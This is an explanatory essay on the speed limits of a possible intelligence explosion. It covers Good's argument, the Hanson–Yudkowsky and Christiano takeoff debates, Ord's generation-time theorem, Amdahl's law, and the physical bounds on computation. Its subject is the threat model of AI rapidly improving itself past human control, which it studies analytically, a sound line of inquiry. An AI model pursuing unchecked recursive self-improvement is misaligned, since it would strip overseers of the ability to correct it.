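# Physical and cognitive limits on how fast an intelligence explosion could proceed

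## What is an intelligence explosion, and how fast would count as fast?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. It is the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design and train its successors, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human researchers to AI far more capable than they are. Estimates of how long it would last range from hours to decades, partly because people disagree about facts, such as how long it takes to train a model, and partly because they use the same words for different things.

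### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
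4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to fault, but "unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion needs a long chain of improvements and one better machine is only a single improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, spells out Good's assumption that each machine will build a successor that is better at AI research than itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, replies to Good that an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that intelligence alone can't provide, such as chips or data.

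Even an unbroken chain of machines designing better machines could be fast or slow. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, so that ten rounds multiply capability about a thousandfold. The process takes ten days if each round takes a day, and a decade if each round takes a year. Good's premises fit both cases, because the existence of a better designer does not determine how long the next design will take. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

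### How a developer makes a model

In each round, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic makes a new model. The work begins with ideas. A researcher might propose a change to the structure of the neural network, a better mix of training data, or a more efficient way of doing the same arithmetic. The speed of this step depends on how fast the researcher, human or AI, can think and on how many good ideas remain.

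Most ideas fail, so researchers test them, typically by training small models with and without the proposed change and comparing the results. The computing power a laboratory uses for these tests is its experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and about 10% for the final training of models that it released.

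The ideas that survive go into a long training run. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token a little better. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the training time for a leading model at about three months.

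Further training on tasks comes next, and usually takes much less time. The model attempts problems in areas such as programming or mathematics, a program checks the answers, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with many recent gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that getting better at tasks with checkable answers also produces all the other skills research requires, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

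Finally, the developer puts the model to use. This stage, called inference, also needs chips. Some copies of the model serve customers. Others stay in the laboratory and help develop the next model by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas.

### Measuring progress

A laboratory can get a more capable model by using more computation or better methods. Researchers measure methods by their algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given capability. If a new technique reaches the same result with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the text prediction of OpenAI's GPT-2 took about one seven-hundredth as much training time in 2026 as in 2019, the year of the model's release. Their collected estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from a factor of 1.5 for the main training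 run at small scale to a factor of ten for the entire process.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, a developer that trains its next model with four times as much computation and methods three times as efficient has increased its effective compute twelvefold. The measure is convenient because it combines gains from hardware and from better algorithms in a single number.

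One way to judge what counts as "fast" is by how long a leap in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take. Forethought's March 2025 analysis estimates that such a leap corresponds to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute, or ten doublings. Effective compute had been doubling about every three months, a pace at which the leap would take two and a half years. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum rate about a hundred times higher, at roughly one doubling a day, which would shorten the leap to less than two weeks. Any real process might not come close to that maximum.

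Effective compute is not the same as intelligence, though. Ord points out that a model of rising efficiency describes an explosion of labour, in which the same chips run more and more copies of an equally able researcher. He treats this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But nobody has a good formula for converting between a thousand competent researchers and one brilliant one.

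### Three feedback loops

Better AI can lead to more effective compute by several routes, which differ greatly in how long they take. Forethought distinguishes three.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other methods used to train models, which produces better AI. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. After a delay of many months, the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, but building a new factory takes years.

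Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI laboratories have direct access to their own data and workflows. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

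If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it would produce a software-only explosion, in which progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays fixed. This version could happen most suddenly, but it is also the least certain. Forethought gives very rough odds of 50% that progress would accelerate with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or conflict. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen with a weak software loop, but only as fast as factories allowed.

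More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already at individual companies, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one that runs through algorithms.

### From useful tools to infinity

Arguments about speed often conflate four claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI helps with AI research, which it has done for years. In 2022, for instance, researchers used an AI system to find more efficient ways to multiply matrices, an operation central to AI training. This kind of help counts as recursive self-improvement, but it does not show that progress is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development in some way.

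A much stronger claim is that AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Full automation also wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Forethought describes how progress could jump when AI takes over the work and then slow down, if each improvement made the next one sufficiently harder to achieve.

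Accelerating progress means that progress keeps getting faster after the jump. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining when AI capabilities grow at a rising rate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. By their rough calculation, the feedback is not yet strong enough for this, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The strongest claim is that capability goes to infinity in a finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. Most other writers use it for any period of sustained acceleration, which is the more useful sense for asking how fast progress could be. As an example of the first sense, suppose capability takes 12 months to double, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before it (12 months, then 9, then 6.75). These times add up to 48 months,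 so on paper capability passes every finite level within four years. As an example that fits only the broader sense, suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by one, two, three, four). Each is still shorter than the last, but the sum grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite.

Ord shows that this second type of growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, is mathematically possible, though standard models leave it out. He is also not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. When a model produces one, it is sensible to assume that something the model omits would keep growth finite.

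### Hours, months, years or decades

The modern argument about speed draws heavily on a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI system's abilities.

The shortest proposed timescale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. He defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 debate that a self-improving AI would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. A processor running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He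 reasoned that the gap between those two numbers is a small part of the whole range of possible step counts, and that it looks large only because of human habit. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. It also works only if the number of computing steps determines how long the process takes, and a laboratory's progress depends on many other things.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) reached a similar conclusion by considering the feedback that begins once an AI rewrites its own methods. He wrote that improvements should then either peter out or run away, and that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce something in between. One reader objected that the growth rate in his example equation could take any value, with no line dividing fast from slow. Another pointed out that the process would at least begin on a human timescale, because humans would do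 the early work of improving the AI, and the AI would depend on the human economy for parts even after that.

Some researchers still defend a timescale of weeks to months. In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in "days, weeks, maybe months", using very little computing power. He remains sympathetic to this scenario but acknowledges that most of his colleagues find it far-fetched.

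Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument with a 2018 essay, thinks takeoff would probably take one to several years. He calls a takeoff slow if world economic output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Salvaggio reports a more recent forecast that also spans a few years. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

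Hanson holds the slowest view, in which change takes a decade or more. In the debate he argued that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, so a single project was unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. In a later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to enter a transition of roughly ten years at some point in the next few centuries.

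The labels "fast" and "slow" can mislead a newcomer. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff would cut that to four years and then to one, and Hanson's transition ends with an economy that doubles every few months or faster. The two sides have also measured takeoff from different starting points. Hanson objected that a rise from insignificance to world domination within a week was far outside historical experience. Yudkowsky replied that it might take "some number of years" to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the rapid part would come afterwards. Elsewhere in the debate, he said that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well.

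Three kinds of limit affect which of these timescales is realistic. The first is computing speed, which determines how many steps a machine can perform per second, and so how quickly an AI can think. The second is the time spent waiting for training runs, experiments and chip factories, which no amount of thinking can remove. In Luuk's model, for example, a more intelligent system chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test takes just as long. The third is how intelligence scales: whether a smarter system is better at AI research by enough to keep up with problems that get harder, and how much it can work out before it needs new evidence.

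## Why does the length of each round of improvement set the pace?

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent r measures how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies its growth rate by 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

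| r | Rate of growth when A doubles | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | Twice as long | Linear |
| 0.5 | Rises 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | Doubles | The same | Exponential |
| 2 | Quadruples | Half as long | Infinite in a finite time |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. A then grows without limit as it approaches a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity, and then worked out that any exponent above 1 does. An exponent closer to 1 only delays the date. If the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after two years when r is 2,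 but only after about 15 years when r is 1.1.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives r from a standard economic model of research, assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of AI software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The extra researchers multiply the rate of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because some of them duplicate each other's work. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Together, these effects give r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, and only measurement can show whether it is.

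The equation dA/dt = A log(A) describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A grows as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, because they would learn from each other. In models like the one above, such growth seems like a rare exception because it falls in a tiny gap between r = 1 and anything larger, but it becomes the normal case once a model includes the time that a round of improvement takes.

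### Growth in rounds

In the growth equation, every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the next one. Real AI development moves in steps, because a laboratory must train a model before using it for research. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the microphone is 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. A smooth curve is a good approximation when the steps are that short, but a poor one when each step takes months.

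Let A_n be the capability of AI after n rounds of improvement, and let T_n be the generation time of round n, meaning how long the round takes. If every round takes a month, only 120 rounds fit into a decade. Each round adds a finite amount to capability, so A_120 is finite, however large the gains. Capability also stays finite over a decade if T_n shrinks but never drops below some positive minimum.

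Ord's theorem sets two conditions for a vertical asymptote, and both must hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total: ΣT_n < ∞.
- The gains add up without limit: ΣΔA_n = ∞, where ΔA_n is the gain from round n.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above a fixed level, however many rounds take place. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before the date ΣT_n, and capability grows past every finite level as that date approaches.

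The second condition isn't met automatically. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI agents, that gains in one iteration do not guarantee gains in the next.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop whose rounds take, say, 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while each round multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two months. Yet this loop has no asymptote, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In a second loop, the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That loop does reach infinity after about eight years, although its first million rounds add only about 14 to its capability. The presence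 of an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress would be over any period that matters in practice.

### Solomonoff's shrinking loop

The best-known example of shrinking rounds comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Ord gives a simplified version, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Suppose they need two years to double computing speed. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on:

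2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both of Ord's conditions hold, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) also included money in its original model. Computing costs had been halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A community twice as large would halve costs in two years. The date of the "infinity point" then depended on how much society spent on artificial scientists. It came after roughly 5 years at the highest spending rate he considered, 11 years at a tenth of that rate and 22 years at a hundredth. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within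 those 11 years.

These models depend on how much each advance in knowledge speeds up computers. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that every advance multiplies computing speed, then weakened this assumption because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He still found a singularity when computing power grew with the square of knowledge, but only exponential progress when it grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

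With a minimum generation time, Solomonoff's loop settles into exponential growth instead of reaching infinity after four years. Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. From then on, computing speed doubles every three months, which is a factor of 16 a year. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast after five.

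### Four phases

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. If each round also multiplies capability by about the same factor, he expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, which is exponential at a human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
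3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Progress is exponential again, but at a machine speed.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks or of the available training data.

On this account, progress accelerates only in the second phase, and the minimum generation time sets the pace of the third. If each round instead added a fixed amount of capability, progress in the third phase would only be linear.

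Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar speed limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number R, much like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, which compares the boost that better AI gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows from cycle to cycle. More chips and researchers make it grow faster, but at best the gain multiplies by R in the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. If R is 2 and this delay is six months, the gain can at most quadruple in a year, however much effort a laboratory adds.

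A delay of months does not by itself rule out a very quick takeoff. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the delay is half a year, and AI goes from general human competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. The transition is shorter than the delay because improvements made before it began are still feeding through into research. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and both thresholds for illustration, so the scenario shows that such a fast transition is mathematically possible, not that it is likely.

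The same is true of loops with a fixed generation time. If each round takes one month and doubles capability, twelve rounds multiply capability by 4,096 (2^12) in a year. Ord agrees that progress without a singularity could be dangerously fast. He notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of human progress. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that he finds such an explosion credible.

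The size of the gain per round matters too. Twelve monthly gains of 10% multiply capability by about three, while a single yearly round could multiply it by ten. Shorter rounds speed up progress only if the gain from each one doesn't shrink in proportion.

### Amdahl's law

How much could AI shorten a round? In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task can save only the time that this part takes. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of:

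1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A laboratory might take 100 days to complete a round of improvement, with its researchers spending 60 days thinking and writing code and 40 days waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. An AI that thinks and codes ten times as fast would cut the 60 days to 6, so the round would take 46 days and be about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the AI could think and code instantly, the 40 days of waiting would remain, and the round would be only 2.5 times as fast.

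*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses this reasoning against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The argument is sound as long as the waiting time stays fixed, but AI might reduce that too. A better researcher could need fewer experiments by choosing more informative ones, and more efficient algorithms could shorten training. If these savings cut the waiting from 40 days to 10, a laboratory whose thinking took no time would complete its rounds ten times as fast. Ord expects such savings to run out eventually and training time to settle at some minimum.

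Even a speed-up of 2.5 times has a large effect when gains compound. If each 100-day round makes AI 1.5 times as capable, a year of rounds multiplies capability by about 4.4. With 40-day rounds and the same gain per round, a year multiplies it by about 40.

Adding more AI researchers doesn't remove the waiting either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Similarly, more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment still contains steps that must happen in order.

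Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly researchers get better at dividing work and combining the results. If this ability keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models of an explosion still apply. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied which of these cases is most realistic.

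### Loops of seconds and loops of decades

A feedback loop can take anywhere from seconds to decades. One short loop Ord mentions is improving a model's scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. An AI can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. Designing a better method for a model's main training run takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the circuits on today's most advanced chips, could take decades.

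The shortest loop doesn't necessarily set the pace for everything else. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an AI that keeps redesigning its scaffold may find some gains, but the model inside stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computation to almost nothing, the other half remains, so overall efficiency can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of time. Some methods also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, researchers can make the program at most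 twice as efficient.

A fast loop can still make a slower one more productive. For example, an AI with a better scaffold may write better training code, which improves the next model and gives it new ways to improve its own scaffold. But the long-run pace depends on the slowest loop that progress requires. A software-only explosion doesn't depend on lithography, so its pace depends on whether better scaffolds and brief additional training can achieve enough without a new main training run.

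### The problem of measuring capability

Capability has so far been treated as a number that can double, but there is no agreed numerical scale for intelligence. The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential, as it does in chess. Players' Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of their odds of winning, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade can correctly be described as improving linearly in its Elo rating or exponentially in its odds.

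The same problem affects claims that AI progress is accelerating. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be slower than exponential on the logarithm of that scale. Ord points out that a vertical asymptote is more robust, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

Some scales break even this rule. If an AI's average time between mistakes goes to infinity on a certain date, its accuracy has reached 100%, but its intelligence is not infinite. Ord has a similar concern about a popular measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take skilled people. It could in principle become infinite if an AI mastered every task of the kinds tested, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Cunningham and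 colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the economy, and the narrow skills could accelerate without the broad ones doing so.

The factor of 4,096 from twelve monthly doublings also means little without a scale. If a chess program's odds of beating a fixed opponent double every month, for example, its Elo rating rises steadily by about 120 points a month.

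No one can tell from a few measurements whether a curve will reach infinity at a finite date. An AI's capability would remain finite at every date if its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, but the first three months, with growth of 10%, 20% and 30%, might look like the start of a singularity. A small measurement error could also make one kind of growth look like another.

Generation time is easier to measure because measuring it doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

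## What limits does physics place on computing?

The laws of physics set the outer limits on how far and how fast an intelligence explosion could go. Erasing information releases heat, changing the state of a physical system takes energy and time, and no signal can travel faster than light. Computer chips are still many orders of magnitude away from the limits on heat and energy, but the speed of light already constrains them.

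### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Erasing sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The basic laws of physics never merge states this way, so anyone who knew the exact final state of every particle could in principle work out the earlier one. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the information about the bit's old value must therefore go somewhere. If it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules and raises their entropy, a measure of disorder, by at least k ln 2. Multiplying this entropy increase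 by the temperature gives the minimum heat released. In a 2016 experiment, researchers flipped a tiny magnetic bit with 44% more energy than the minimum. Fast erasure takes more energy because the minimum applies only when the process is very slow.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, roughly 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Less precise arithmetic takes less energy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put the lowest energy per operation available in early 2025 at about 10^−13 joules.

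The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which over 30 years is about 10^15 per second. On that estimate, the brain uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, about 35 times less than an H100 but still millions of times the Landauer minimum. This comparison is rough because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain's equivalent in FLOP could be much higher or lower.

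### Where a chip's energy goes

CMOS chips, which include nearly all of today's processors, could never close the whole gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of it they could close. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably. A circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers alone has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in a typical operation, and the control circuits around it can raise that number tenfold.

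Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic, because each signal has to charge a wire. The arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending a single bit across the chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and fetching one from a separate memory chip takes about 5.

Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all these quantities and reached a central estimate of 200 times the H100's energy efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times. For now, electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But if chips kept getting cheaper after their energy efficiency stopped improving, the cost of electricity would limit how far the price of computation could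 fall.

Reversible computing could use less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate loses information, because it outputs 0 for three of the four possible input pairs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps alone can perform any computation. A reversible computer would have no minimum energy per operation in principle, although it would still need energy to erase its errors. Engineers have built small reversible circuits. Large ones would need a substantial redesign, because they have to recover the stored energy that ordinary transistors mostly lose as heat by discharging quickly.

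### How energy limits speed

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a single step can happen. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs a time of at least

t = h / 4E

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind. E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

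The proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts, each with a definite energy E_n and oscillating at a frequency of E_n/h. The state's overlap with its starting point falls to zero only when the parts have drifted far enough out of step to cancel, and low-energy parts drift slowly. Margolus and Levitin showed that full cancellation takes at least a time of h/(4E), where E is the average energy. Earlier results used the spread of energies instead of the average. Those results set no speed limit for a computer with a fixed amount of energy, because the spread can be enormous even when the average is small.

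A system with energy E that flips back and forth between two states can change up to 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. One that passes through a long sequence of states can change half as often. At this slower rate, each extra joule of energy in a computer allows at most 3 × 10^33 more operations per second.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He combined Planck's constant with the energy of matter, E = mc², to get about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram of computer. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, a problem the Margolus-Levitin proof avoids.

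In a 2000 paper in *Nature*, the MIT physicist Lloyd applied the newer bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy went into logic, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second. The laptop's rate is more than 10^31 times higher.

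No one could build such a laptop with any known technology. It would contain radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, still about 10^21 times as many as the H100's transistors perform.

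These bounds apply to the total amount of computation, so they stay the same however a designer divides the energy among logic gates. Concentrating the energy in fewer gates makes each one faster. How quickly a computer can finish a chain of dependent steps also depends on the computer's size.

### The speed of light

During one clock cycle of an H100, light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum. The table compares this with some typical distances, assuming a rack 2 metres tall and a large data centre 500 metres across.

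| Path | Time for light to cross | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Across an H100 chip (2.9 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.17 |
| From top to bottom of a rack | 6.7 nanoseconds | 12 |
| Across a data centre | 1.7 microseconds | 3,100 |
| Between sites 1,000 km apart | 3.3 milliseconds | 6 million |

Signals in real computers travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, and the thin wires on a chip add further delays. A request and its reply together also cover the distance twice.

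Better algorithms and transistors cannot make signals travel faster than light. Engineers can reduce the resulting delays only by shortening the distances or arranging the work so that its parts wait for each other less often. Shortening distances conflicts with saving energy, because one way to reduce the energy needed to charge wires is to space them further apart. How much the speed of light limits AI depends on how often thinking or training requires distant chips to exchange results.

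In Lloyd's laptop, a much faster machine, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, so most of the work would have to run in parallel. Communication would keep up with the flipping only if someone compressed the laptop's one kilogram into a black hole with a radius of about 10^−27 metres. Large memories have a similar problem, since reading 10^23 bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

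### How much room is left

In an analysis for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits. They described the work as a rough research note and did not consider regulation or other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
| Chip technology | 6, including 2 with the present kind of chip | 19 |
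| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 33 |

The software figure starts from the 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs in a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a future model, which they called GPT-6, would need 10^29 FLOP of training. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training could become 5 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They argued that human learning is also far from optimal, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. Forethought's analysis a month later gives 13 in its summary and 12 in its detailed estimate.

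The second step is mostly judgement, and newer figures cast doubt on the first. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes the later training on tasks. If such a model counts as equal to an educated adult, the gap to human learning is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the room left for software shrinks from 13 orders of magnitude to about 10. That comparison is debatable, because AI models are far better than people at some things and worse at others.

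For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues based the first 2 orders of magnitude of improvement on Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate. The full 6 orders of magnitude assume chips that operate at Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If each 8-bit operation requires ten erasures, such chips could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in early 2025.

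That limit is probably too high for irreversible chips. With Ho and colleagues' most favourable values for switching transistors, a joule is enough for only about 10^18 operations, even if the operations use 4-bit numbers and the wires use no energy. Reversible computing could raise the limit again.

The estimate for chip production is based on how much energy is available. AI chips were using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would multiply this by another billion. The estimate does not include how long it would take to build the factories and solar panels.

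### From distance to speed

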